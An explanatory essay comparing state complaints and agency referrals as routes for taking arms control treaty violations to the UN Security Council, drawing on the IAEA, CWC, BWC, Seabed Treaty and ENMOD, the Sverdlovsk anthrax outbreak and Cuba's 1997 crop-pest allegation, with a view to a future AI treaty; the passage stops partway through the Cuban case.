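# State Complaints and Agency Referrals: Two Ways of Bringing Treaty Violations to the UN Security Council, and Which Would Suit an AI Treaty

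## How can a suspected treaty violation reach the Security Council?

Several arms control treaties name the United Nations Security Council as the place to take a suspected violation. The Council is the UN body mainly responsible for international peace and security, and it can order sanctions that member states must apply. A case can reach it in two ways. In a *state complaint*, one party to a treaty accuses another before the Council. In an *agency referral*, an international institution reports the violation based on its inspectors' findings, usually after a board of member states has approved the report.

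Russia complained directly to the Council on 24 October 2022, in a letter to its president accusing the United States and Ukraine of violating the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans germ weapons. Russia needed no other state's approval to send the letter, which Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes. Iran's case went through an agency instead. On 9 September 2026, the 35-state Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, voted to report Iran to the Council. According to the Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the underlying breach concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating.

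No international treaty on artificial intelligence is in force. Anyone drafting one would have to decide who holds the *trigger*, the power to start formal proceedings against a state that seems to be cheating. State complaints and agency referrals are the main precedents.

### Three steps, and who takes them

On either route, a case passes through three steps. Somebody detects suspicious activity and establishes the facts, somebody decides that those facts amount to a breach (the *finding of non-compliance*), and somebody refers the matter to the Council. In 2022 the Russian government took all three steps itself. In the Iranian case, inspectors gathered the facts and the Board found non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but the Board needed another resolution, almost fifteen months later, to report the breach to the Council.

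Drafters have often deliberately separated fact-finding from judgment. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose permanent expert staff is called the Technical Secretariat. Drawing on the legal scholar Thilo Marauhn, Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the inspectors' fact-finding is the decisive first step, and that the OPCW's political bodies then make the legal and political assessment. The staff must relate its facts to the specific suspicion without prejudging the verdict.

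Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also notes that the convention is vague about who determines whether a state has complied. Some negotiators insisted that each party should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council, the OPCW's board of 41 states, to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Executive Council has this power, because it can decide by majority, whereas the full conference of parties must first seek consensus.

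The IAEA procedure also has several stages. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, divides it into steps that begin with the inspectors' report to the director-general, and notes that the last three can happen one after another or at the same time. A finding and a referral can therefore fall on the same day in one case and more than a year apart in another.

The table shows who takes each step under five agreements. One of these, the *Seabed Treaty* (1971), bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. Another, the ENMOD Convention, bans hostile manipulation of the environment. A state that has reason to believe another is violating the convention may complain to the Security Council, according to a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026).

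| Agreement | Who establishes the facts | Who finds a breach | Who refers the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Treaty | The parties, by their own observation and by inspections they agree on | No common body; the doubting party judges | Any party |
| BWC | The accusing party; there are no treaty inspectors | The accusing party | Any party |
| ENMOD Convention | The accusing party, which can ask for a committee of experts | The accusing party | Any party |
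| IAEA Statute | Inspectors, who report through the director-general | Board of Governors (35 states) | Board of Governors |
| CWC | The Technical Secretariat and its inspectors | Executive Council (41 states), by inference from the text | Executive Council in grave and urgent cases; the conference of all parties in grave cases |

The two routes differ in the order of their steps as well as in who takes them. Under the IAEA Statute, the inspectors report first and the Security Council hears of the case last. A state complaint can reverse this order. BWC parties undertake to cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts, and Russia's 2022 letter came with a draft resolution to create an investigating commission. If enough Council members had voted for it, an international inquiry into the facts would have followed the accusation.

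An agency board's voting rules can determine whether a referral passes. The IAEA's Board decides most questions, including referrals, by a simple majority of those present and voting. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, to decide matters of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA resolution on Iran passed with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions. If the CWC's rule had applied to the IAEA's 35-member Board, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one.

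### What the Council can do with a case

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, according to a CNN fact sheet. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that the resolution then passes if it has nine votes in favour.

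The nine-vote minimum and the veto are separate obstacles. Any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their support, even if none of them is a permanent member. Sievers and Daws, who write on Council procedure, use the word "veto" only when a permanent member's negative vote defeats a text that has at least nine votes in favour. In one example they give, the United States and Australia opposed a draft and five members abstained. The draft had only eight votes in favour, so the American "no" was not a veto. Russia's 2022 draft also failed to get nine votes, by a much wider margin.

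Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, although states argued in the UN's early years over which questions counted as procedural. Council members have long treated the adoption of an agenda as procedural. A permanent member can therefore rarely prevent the Council from hearing an accusation, but it can stop the Council from acting on it.

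The Council's options depend on which part of the UN Charter it uses. Chapter VI concerns the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to one, to judge whether it is likely to endanger international peace. The Council may then recommend procedures or terms of settlement, but states are free to reject them.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter covers enforcement. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can turn to military action under Article 42. Member states must carry out such decisions, so a government that wants sanctions against a violator usually seeks action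 under Chapter VII.

A treaty violation does not by itself meet either chapter's conditions, which concern danger to peace. The Council can decline to act on a proven violation or act against a state that has violated no treaty. The IAEA's Board addressed this gap in September 2005, when it first found Iran non-compliant. Peter Jenkins, a former ambassador to the agency, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that the Board's resolution found both that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance and that the case raised questions within the Council's competence. He thinks the link was sound because board members had in practice asked whether each case had implications for international peace and security.

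One Charter rule could in theory weaken the veto in treaty cases. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, so a permanent member accused of a violation could not block an investigation of itself. Chapter VII has no such rule. The rule also did not stop Russia from voting for its own draft in November 2022, or the United States, one of the two accused states, from voting against it. Lawyers could argue that the draft did not fall under Chapter VI, or that the matter was a "situation" and not a "dispute". These arguments are easy to make, which is a good reason not to rely on the rule in a new treaty.

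### Complaining without a treaty clause

A state can bring a suspected violation to the Security Council even if the treaty has no complaint clause. Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, any UN member may bring any dispute, or any situation that might give rise to one, to the attention of the Council or the General Assembly. A state outside the UN may do the same for a dispute to which it is a party if it accepts the Charter's duties of peaceful settlement. The Council's papers include accusations of germ warfare from long before the BWC existed. A background paper by the United Nations (2004) cites, under a Security Council document number, the allegations that North Korea and China made against UN forces in 1952.

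Complaint clauses therefore add little to a state's access to the Security Council. They do add duties, such as the BWC parties' promise to cooperate with an investigation, and they may make an accusation look more like normal treaty business than like an attack. It is hard to tell how much that second effect matters.

Article 35 applies to states, so an agency's power to report a violation must come from elsewhere. The IAEA's comes from its Statute, and the OPCW's comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's *Article XII* obliges the conference of all parties to bring cases of particular gravity to both the General Assembly and the Security Council, a duty the conference cited again in a 2023 decision (OPCW, 2023). Parties to a treaty without a complaint clause can still go to the Council under the Charter. An agency has no comparable right, so if the drafters leave out agency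 referral, a willing government would have to take the inspectors' findings to the Council.

### How independent is an agency referral?

Agency referral is only partly independent of governments. The IAEA Statute and the CWC both protect inspectors' work by barring the director-general and staff from seeking or taking instructions from governments. But boards made up of states decide whether there has been a breach and whether to refer it, and the IAEA Statute places the agency's director-general under the authority and control of its Board.

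Jenkins calls the Board "a political body" and notes that its members, like those of the Security Council, take instructions from their governments. The Statute neither defines non-compliance nor sets a deadline for reporting it. Jenkins defends this latitude because it leaves room for diplomacy. He was responding to a 2009 report by the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which wanted the agency to keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council.

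Unlike on the Council, no member of the agencies' boards has a veto. Only Russia, China and Niger voted against reporting Iran in September 2026, and the report went ahead. Russia and China can still veto any action the Council might take in response. An agency can therefore put an accusation on record over a great power's objections if enough other governments on its board vote for it.

### Three tests for comparing the routes

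Each route can be judged by the quality of its evidence, by its exposure to politicization, and by whether states use it at all.

*Quality of evidence* depends on who collected the facts, whether anyone else can check them, and how directly they relate to the alleged breach. Trapp names three conditions for the OPCW's work: competent staff who take no outside instructions, legal immunities that let inspectors act freely, and scientifically validated methods that work in the field. A government that uses its own intelligence to accuse another need not meet any of these conditions. Its information may still be excellent, but other states have to take more of it on trust.

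*Politicization* occurs when alliances and rivalries, rather than evidence, influence whether a case is raised, found proven or acted on. An agency only partly protects against it. According to Trapp, the OPCW handled compliance problems well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria's war, after which geopolitical interests polarized its decision-making bodies.

*Use* is the simplest test to apply but the hardest to interpret. States may leave a procedure idle because nobody has broken the treaty, or because they suspect violations and prefer not to accuse anyone. Frequent use could equally reflect frivolous accusations. Still, the differences in use are large. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance at the IAEA up to June 2022. Russia became the first state to activate the BWC's complaint clause later that year, 47 years after the convention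 entered into force. Parties to a treaty with an inspectorate can also be slow to act. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, reports that the CWC's parties did not invoke the treaty's article on sanctions and other measures against violators until April 2021, when they used it against Syria. The treaty had then been in force for 24 years.

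## What do the complaint clauses say, and why have two of them never been used?

Russia invoked the BWC in its letter of October 2022, but no state is known to have taken a case to the Council under the Seabed Treaty or the ENMOD Convention, although both have been in force for more than 45 years. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (CCD) in Geneva negotiated all three treaties between 1969 and 1976, each from a draft supplied by the United States and the Soviet Union. Their complaint clauses still differ a good deal in what a state that suspects a violation can do before it turns to the Council.

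### The Seabed Treaty: observation first, referral last

Under Article III of the *Seabed Treaty*, each party may observe what other parties do on the ocean floor beyond the twelve-mile zone, as long as it does not interfere. If "reasonable doubts" remain, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity must consult. If that fails, the doubting state notifies all the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on any further checks they agree to, which may include an inspection. Other states in the region and any party that asks can take part. The state that began the procedure then sends all parties a report. If a "serious question" still remains after these steps, a party may refer the matter to the Council.

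The weak point of Article III is that when the parties know who owns a suspicious installation, nobody can inspect it under the article unless the owner agrees. If nobody claims the installation, the doubting state must first make inquiries among the parties. If these do not identify the owner, it may inspect on its own initiative and invite the neighbouring states to take part.

Even an agreed inspection might not have allowed inspectors inside a seabed facility. In October 1969 the American delegate, James Leonard, told the CCD that entering a facility or opening its equipment would be impractical and unnecessary, because the pressure at such depths could destroy the object and kill people. He thought it was enough to bring ships close and look, which the freedom of the high seas already allowed.

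The negotiators read the sequence less strictly than the text suggests. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said in April 1970 that any party could apply directly to the Council without consulting anyone. The final wording, however, allows referral only after consultations have failed. The difference matters little in practice, since an impatient government could use its ordinary right under the UN Charter to go to the Council.

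### The BWC: consultation, then accusation

The BWC has no observation stage and no inspections. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult and cooperate to solve any problems, directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. Under Article VI, a party that "finds" another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence supporting it and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council opens an investigation, every party, including the accused, must cooperate.

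This order means the complaining state has to reach its own finding before any international body has examined the facts, even though the best evidence will often be inside the suspected state's laboratories. But little stops a government with thin evidence from complaining, because the complaint "should" include evidence, a weaker word than "shall", and nobody screens complaints before they reach the Council.

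### ENMOD: a committee that cannot vote

The 1977 *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, known as ENMOD because it deals with environmental modification, repeats the BWC's promise of consultation almost word for word, but adds a Consultative Committee of Experts, which the BWC lacks. Any party can ask the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, to convene the committee, and he must do so within one month. Any party may appoint an expert to it. The Secretary-General or his representative chairs the meetings, and each expert can request information and assistance from states and international organizations through the chair. The committee sends the Secretary-General a summary of its findings of fact, which he distributes to all parties.

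The committee can vote on procedure but not on substance, and its summary must include all the views and information the experts have heard. The accused state's friends therefore cannot vote to leave out an unwelcome fact, but the summary may consist of contradictory views from two groups of experts. Governments choose the experts, who have no right to enter anyone's territory. The committee's task is to find facts and offer expert views, not to declare a breach.

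A party can also skip the committee and complain directly to the Council if it has "reason to believe" that another party is in breach. On paper this is an easier test to meet than the BWC's, which lets a party complain when it "finds" a breach.

### What the clauses add to the Charter

Any UN member may already bring a dispute to the Security Council, so these clauses are useful only for what they add to that right.

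| | Seabed Treaty | BWC | ENMOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for going to the Council | A "serious question" remains after consultation and cooperation | The party "finds" a breach | The party has "reason to believe" there is a breach |
| Evidence expected | None specified | All possible evidence | All relevant information and all possible evidence |
| Fact-finding before the Council acts | Observation, then whatever checks the parties agree on | Whatever procedures the parties agree on | Committee of experts, at one party's request |
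| Duty to cooperate with a Council investigation | None in the treaty | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to help a victim that asks | None in the treaty | Yes, if the Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger | Yes, if the Council decides that a violation has harmed it or is likely to |

The duty to cooperate is probably the most useful addition. A party to the BWC or ENMOD has promised in advance to help with an investigation, so a refusal would itself break the treaty, and other states could cite that refusal. But the duty begins only once the Council has started an investigation, which any permanent member can veto.

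Both treaties also provide that the Council "shall inform" the parties of the results. The Council is not a party to either treaty, so this is closer to a request than an obligation. The expectation of evidence is also only weakly binding, but other governments can cite it when they think an accusation is unsupported.

### Small states and the ocean floor

The Soviet Union's first draft for the seabed, in March 1969, would have banned every military use of the ocean floor beyond twelve miles and opened all installations to inspection on a reciprocal basis. The Soviet negotiators modelled the inspection rule on the Outer Space Treaty's rule for stations on the Moon. The United States replied in May with a draft that covered only weapons of mass destruction. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States objected that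 no state claimed jurisdiction over the Moon, whereas many claimed parts of the seabed, where all kinds of activity were already under way. The United States also regarded its submarine surveillance systems on the ocean floor as essential to its defence, and the Soviet draft would have banned them.

The joint draft that the two powers presented on 7 October 1969 kept the narrower American ban. It gave each party a right to verify, alone or with another party's help, and a duty to consult. It did not provide for inspections, and several delegations objected at once.

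Canada's George Ignatieff asked what a worried coastal state could do if consultation failed. His delegation proposed advance notice followed by inspection. Access to the installation would have been a last resort, and states could have made a final appeal to the Security Council. States without the technology could have sought help through the Secretary-General. Ignatieff conceded that states could already go to the Council under the Charter, but he thought an express reference would reassure them. India's delegate asked how anyone could tell what lay on the seabed if a nuclear power need neither disclose its activities nor allow access. Brazil's delegate complained that the sponsors had paid too little attention to smaller states.

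Others wanted simpler arrangements for verification. Czechoslovakia supported recourse to the Council but considered a permanent inspectorate expensive and unnecessary because human activity at such depths was still rudimentary. Leonard said it would be a mistake to turn verification over to the UN and preferred informal consultation between the states concerned.

By April 1970 the sponsors had added inspections and the right to refer a case to the Council but, as Leonard acknowledged, had left out international procedures and any role for the Secretary-General. The final treaty restored part of this by allowing a party to verify through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", but it does not identify any. In December 1970 the General Assembly approved the text by 104 votes to two, with two abstentions.

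### Keeping the facts away from the veto

Canada's proposal touched on a wider problem. If only the Council can order an investigation, a permanent member can use its veto to prevent any official finding of fact, as well as to block sanctions later.

Britain tried to avoid this in its 1969 draft for a treaty on biological weapons. A state that believed it had suffered a germ attack would have complained to the Secretary-General, who would have investigated and reported to the Council. Under an accompanying draft resolution, the Council would have authorized such investigations in advance, so that he would not need a vote each time. Other suspected breaches, such as secret production, would still have gone straight to the Council. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971 did not give the Secretary-General this role, and neither does the BWC.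 Sweden continued to argue for separating fact-finding from the Council's political judgment. At the BWC's first review conference, in 1980, it proposed an amendment to create a consultative committee, but the parties have never amended the convention.

The idea did better in ENMOD. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, says that the two powers again tabled identical drafts in August 1975, and that intensive negotiations produced a modified text the following year. Under that text, the committee of experts must meet if any one party requests it. A permanent member of the Council can send an expert to dispute everything, but it cannot stop the committee from meeting. The Council kept the power to open a formal investigation, with which parties must cooperate. The General Assembly approved the convention by 96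 votes to eight, with 30 abstentions, which was much weaker support than it gave the Seabed Treaty.

States soon tried to add a similar committee to the Seabed Treaty, whose first review conference met in June 1977, a month after ENMOD opened for signature. Japan suggested a consultative body of experts as an intermediate step before the Council, and Canada cited the ENMOD committee as a model. The American delegate doubted that changes would be useful for the time being. The conference settled for interpreting the existing consultation provisions as already allowing interested parties to agree to use groups of experts, which meant that a suspected violator could still refuse. Canada's delegate warned that the Seabed Treaty's Article III should not serve as a precedent for agreements of a different character.

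### The record of disuse

The 1977 conference noted with satisfaction that no party had needed Article III's procedures on consultation, inspection or referral, but the United States concluded that their practical effectiveness remained untested. Nobody can say how often states have used the first stage, observation, because a navy that examines a foreign installation with sonar need not tell anyone.

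There is less evidence from later years. Two more review conferences followed, in 1983 and 1989, and the 1989 meeting confirmed the earlier results, according to FAS. According to the overview in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Seabed Treaty* pages, a 1992 informal discussion at the Conference on Disarmament, the CCD's successor, concluded that a fourth was unnecessary. Neither history mentions a complaint or an inspection in any year, but without review conferences the parties no longer have a regular occasion to confirm that there have been none.

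The formal record is clearer for ENMOD. The parties declared in 1984 that they had faithfully observed the convention, and in 1992 their second review conference noted with satisfaction that none of them had found it necessary to use the complaint procedure. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), both legal advisers at the ICRC, write in *ENMOD* that the convention has never given rise to a formal complaint or to litigation.

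The committee of experts came closest to meeting in 1992. The United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique provisoire de la 6ème séance* (1992), the record of the conference's closing meeting, shows that Canada and several other states had tried and failed to get the conference to convene it. They wanted the experts to clarify what the convention covered and had no accusation to make. Sweden also hoped that a meeting of experts would consider future verification measures. Canada's delegate, Peggy Mason, announced that her government would consult others about requesting the committee before the end of 1994. She also insisted that the conference was satisfied with the absence of complaints, not with the parties' failure to use the consultation procedures.

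Canada did not need approval from the conference or anyone else to make the request. Yet the committee appears never to have met. UNODA mentions no meeting of it in its history of the convention, and Murphy and Obregón Gieseken describe it only as something a party can still request. In 2013 the Secretary-General asked the parties whether they wanted a third review conference, but fewer than the required ten said yes.

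### Was there anything to complain about?

One explanation is that states had little to gain from cheating. American negotiators argued in 1969 that a seabed installation for nuclear weapons would have to be large and elaborate, that building it would be difficult to conceal, and that nobody would break the treaty for one or two weapons. Nuclear powers also had a better option in submarines, which kept their missiles mobile and hidden. Leonard told the CCD that a submarine would not violate the treaty even if it anchored to the seabed or rested on it. In 1977 the British delegate described the treaty as a useful pre-emptive measure, negotiated before anyone had introduced the weapons it banned.

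This explanation is convincing for the Seabed Treaty, so the absence of complaints over half a century is almost no evidence of how well Article III would work against a state that wanted to cheat.

Why no state has used ENMOD's complaint clause depends on what the convention prohibits. Jarose, a legal scholar at the University of Adelaide, notes in *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) that states never developed ways to trigger natural disasters as weapons. If the convention covers only such techniques, there has been nothing to report. But she argues from the treaty's text, its drafting records and later practice that it also covers cruder methods such as burning, poisoning and physically shifting land. Armies have an obvious use for these methods, so if she is right, the lack of complaints needs another explanation.

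### How high are ENMOD's thresholds?

An act violates ENMOD if it is a hostile use of an environmental modification technique, if it damages another party, and if its effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". One of these three effects is enough. The negotiators recorded what they meant in a set of Understandings outside the convention itself:

- *Widespread* effects cover an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
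- *Long-lasting* effects continue for months, or approximately a season.
- *Severe* effects seriously or significantly disrupt or damage people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other property.

These figures are not especially high, and a large wildfire can exceed the first. States have nevertheless tried to clarify or remove the wording, in the original negotiations and at the review conferences, but UNODA reports that they never reached consensus on removing it.

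The definition of a technique causes more trouble. Article II covers techniques that change the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", and the Understandings list earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in weather or ocean currents as examples of the results. Most commentators have concluded that the treaty concerns only very advanced technology. Jarose points out that, on this reading, a scientific method of triggering a volcanic eruption might violate the convention, while an attack on a mountainside to start a landslide would not, even if both did the same damage.

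Iraq's destruction of Kuwaiti oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War shows how such a reading can rule out a complaint. The legal writer Laura Edgerton, whose analysis Jarose cites, concluded that the fires fell outside ENMOD because Iraq was not trying to change the climate and so had not deliberately manipulated natural processes. A complaint would have failed anyway, because Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it.

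Governments were no closer to agreement the following year. According to the United Nations record, Mason spoke of a fundamental disagreement over the convention's objectives. At least one party had maintained that the convention only banned a method of warfare and had nothing to do with protecting the environment. Some delegations had described it as a treaty about exotic technologies that were still fictional, but had also accepted that it covered herbicides, which are not exotic. The conference did agree that the hostile use of herbicides could violate the convention. Canada, Finland and the Netherlands thought the level of technology should not matter.

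A complaining state would therefore have to argue about what the treaty bans before anyone weighed its evidence, which could well deter it from complaining. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the published record contains no example of a government that considered a complaint and dropped it for this reason.

### Who can see a violation?

In 1977 the Dutch delegate told the Seabed Treaty's review conference that his country, and presumably most of the others present, had no means of detecting a violation and depended on the great powers for information. He could accept this for a treaty of such limited scope, but not for more ambitious agreements. Sweden doubted that anyone could measure how well states were watching such vast areas. Romania noted that the treaty had no system for sharing what the technically advanced states learned about the oceans.

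Article III addressed this problem by allowing a state without the means to check to ask another party for help. The weaker state therefore depends on a willing partner, very likely one of the powers whose weapons the treaty was meant to keep off the seabed.

Countries such as the Netherlands and Romania may never have complained because they could not monitor the oceans well, but that does not easily explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never did. Both had far better means of watching the oceans and, during the Cold War, strong reasons to embarrass each other. In 1977 the United States said it had no evidence of any violation, and the Soviet Union said it knew of no doubtful case. The most likely reason for the lack of complaints is still that there were no violations.

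Visibility matters less with ENMOD because the damage the convention covers is large by definition. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken add that UN bodies and private organizations now regularly document environmental harm in war zones, so it has become easier to show that damage meets the thresholds. It may be harder to prove that someone caused the damage on purpose.

### ENMOD's standing in 2026

Recent legal writing treats ENMOD as neglected but not obsolete. The convention has 78 parties, including every permanent member of the Security Council except France, but only nine states have joined in the past 20 years. In October 2024 Nigeria and the EU member states, many of which already belong, pledged to consider joining. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken argue that the old objection that the banned techniques are hypothetical is weakening as work on geoengineering and biotechnology advances. They advocate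 wider membership, and their examples show growing technical capability but no military programme to use it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has not fully settled on the broader reading. Its May 2026 factsheet, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, describes a ban on manipulating natural processes in ways that could produce hurricanes, tidal waves or changes in climate. *ENMOD*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, cites similar wording from an ICRC factsheet as an example of the narrow view. But the 2026 factsheet also includes the 1992 conclusion on herbicides, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow view.

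The war between Russia and Ukraine is the most obvious test, because both states are parties. Jarose calls enforcement through the Security Council a significant shortcoming, because it limits the chance of formal action when a major power is responsible. She sees more promise in diplomatic pressure, including complaints and public denunciations that cite the treaty. The committee of experts could also add to that pressure. Ukraine could request it without the Council's consent, and Russia could do little more than appoint an expert to argue its side.

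## How did states handle suspected biological weapons violations before 2022?

The complaint procedures in the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD may have gone unused because nobody was cheating, but the Soviet Union did violate the BWC. It ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty, and by 1980 the United States had reason to suspect this. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping insects on its crops. Neither the United States nor Cuba complained to the Security Council. Both relied on Article V, in which the parties promise to consult one another, and neither obtained an agreed account of the facts.

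### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. Anthrax mainly affects livestock, and people usually catch it through the skin, only rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. According to the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, inhalational anthrax is so unusual in nature that it should raise suspicion of a deliberate event.

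American officials had to work out what had happened without visiting the city and without tissue samples or patient records. Soviet émigrés described an accident at a military site, and by early 1980 the émigré and West German press had printed similar accounts.

In March 1980, during the BWC's first review conference in Geneva, American diplomats raised the outbreak privately in Moscow. The State Department then said publicly that it had asked whether a lethal agent had been present in quantities the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government replied within days that people had fallen ill from contaminated meat. The review conference ended on schedule, and the United States did not take the matter to the Council.

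The United States probably didn't take the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to the Security Council mainly because its evidence was weak. The BWC lets a state keep dangerous organisms for protective purposes such as vaccine research, so even proof that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory would not have established a breach. The United States would have had to show how much anthrax the facility held and why. A complaint would also have exposed its intelligence to public challenge, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. Diplomatic courtesy is an unlikely reason, because Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in 1981 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia.

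According to Guillemin's *Anthrax*, the official Soviet explanation was that 64 people had died from tainted meat sold on the black market. This was hard to disprove from abroad, because anthrax occurs in livestock and animals near Sverdlovsk had died of it.

Some of the later inquiry took place through private scientific contacts. In 1986 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sought help from Martin Kaplan, who led the Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists concerned with arms control. He asked Kaplan to renew his request for information about the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Kaplan passed the request to the Soviet disarmament ambassador in Geneva on 7 July, and the Soviet embassy in Washington invited Meselson to Moscow on 23 August (Meselson, 1986, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*). In 1988 Soviet doctors told American audiences that contaminated meat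 had caused the outbreak, and Meselson at first considered this explanation plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin contradicted the official account. He had run the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, when the outbreak occurred. On 27 May 1992, the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* quoted him as saying that the military had caused it.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team began work in Sverdlovsk the same year. The KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the scientists interviewed local physicians and victims' families, visited cemeteries, and used an official list of people who had died. Two local pathologists had also kept notes and tissue from their autopsies. Decades later, other scientists recovered the bacterium's genome from this tissue, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes.

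In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped the victims' homes and workplaces to work out where each person had been at the start of April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone, about four kilometres long, between the military facility and the city's southern limit. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line. The zone ran parallel to the northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Black-market meat was unlikely to have caused illness in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, and the team concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the facility.

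The number of victims remains uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. A later paper, *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, counts 77 confirmed inhalational cases and 68 deaths over 43 days. It adds that the release may have contained as little as several milligrams of spores.

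The map showed where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory was doing with it, which was what mattered under the treaty. Later accounts describe what happened inside. According to one, workers removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also blames a removed filter, and states that the facility was processing anthrax for use in missiles. It calls the leak the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the BWC took effect.

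In consultations under Article V, the United States asked one question about the outbreak, and the Soviet Union answered it falsely. Local doctors, bereaved families and visiting academics established the facts. Yeltsin's admission came thirteen years after the outbreak, and the scientific study appeared two years later.

### How consultation became a formal meeting

Article V originally gave the parties no procedure for consulting one another. In 1972, before the treaty had entered into force, the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat argued that direct consultation is "redundant" between friendly countries and "inoperative" between countries at war or otherwise unwilling to cooperate (quoted in Zanders, 2023, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*).

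The parties agreed at successive review conferences on what Article V should mean in practice, without amending it. The fullest account is *Treaties are like roses* (The Trench, 2022) by Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings since 1996. In 1980 the parties agreed that Article V included the right to request a consultative meeting of experts, open to every party. They specified little about the procedure, not even how soon the meeting had to be held.

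In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention confirmed the right to call a consultative meeting and agreed to cooperate with it in clarifying matters that were "ambiguous and unresolved". They also allowed the meeting, or any single party, to seek specialized assistance through UN procedures. They began an annual exchange of information on subjects such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Governments were now expected to report an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk, but nobody could compel them to file a report or check whether it was true.

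The timetable for a *formal consultative meeting* dates from 1991. A state sends its request to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's official papers (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They must inform all parties immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements. The formal meeting must open within 60 days of the request. The participating states share the cost.

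One government could therefore call a meeting of the parties, and no vote or veto could stop it. But the meeting had no inspectors of its own and no right to enter a laboratory or take samples. The parties also left most of the rules of procedure unwritten, and if consensus failed, they had only a reference to the rules of their review conferences.

### Cuba's crop-pest allegation

Cuba was the first to use the new procedure. On 21 October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a US State Department crop duster releasing what they described as a white or greyish mist over Matanzas province. The crop duster was used to destroy drug crops and had permission to cross Cuba on its way to Colombia via Grand Cayman. On 18 December, Cuban authorities found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages vegetables, in the same province. They concluded that the crop duster had released it.

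Cuba asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December. In February 1997 the US government replied that its pilot had seen the airliner flying below him and used a smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba told the UN Secretary-General about the infestation in March and asked the Food and Agriculture Organization for help fighting it. In April it sent the Secretary-General a formal accusation. The State Department called this "deliberate disinformation" and repeated the smoke generator explanation. The Los Angeles Times article *Cuba Accuses U.S. of Waging Bug Warfare* (1997) also reports the American claims that the aircraft carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel.

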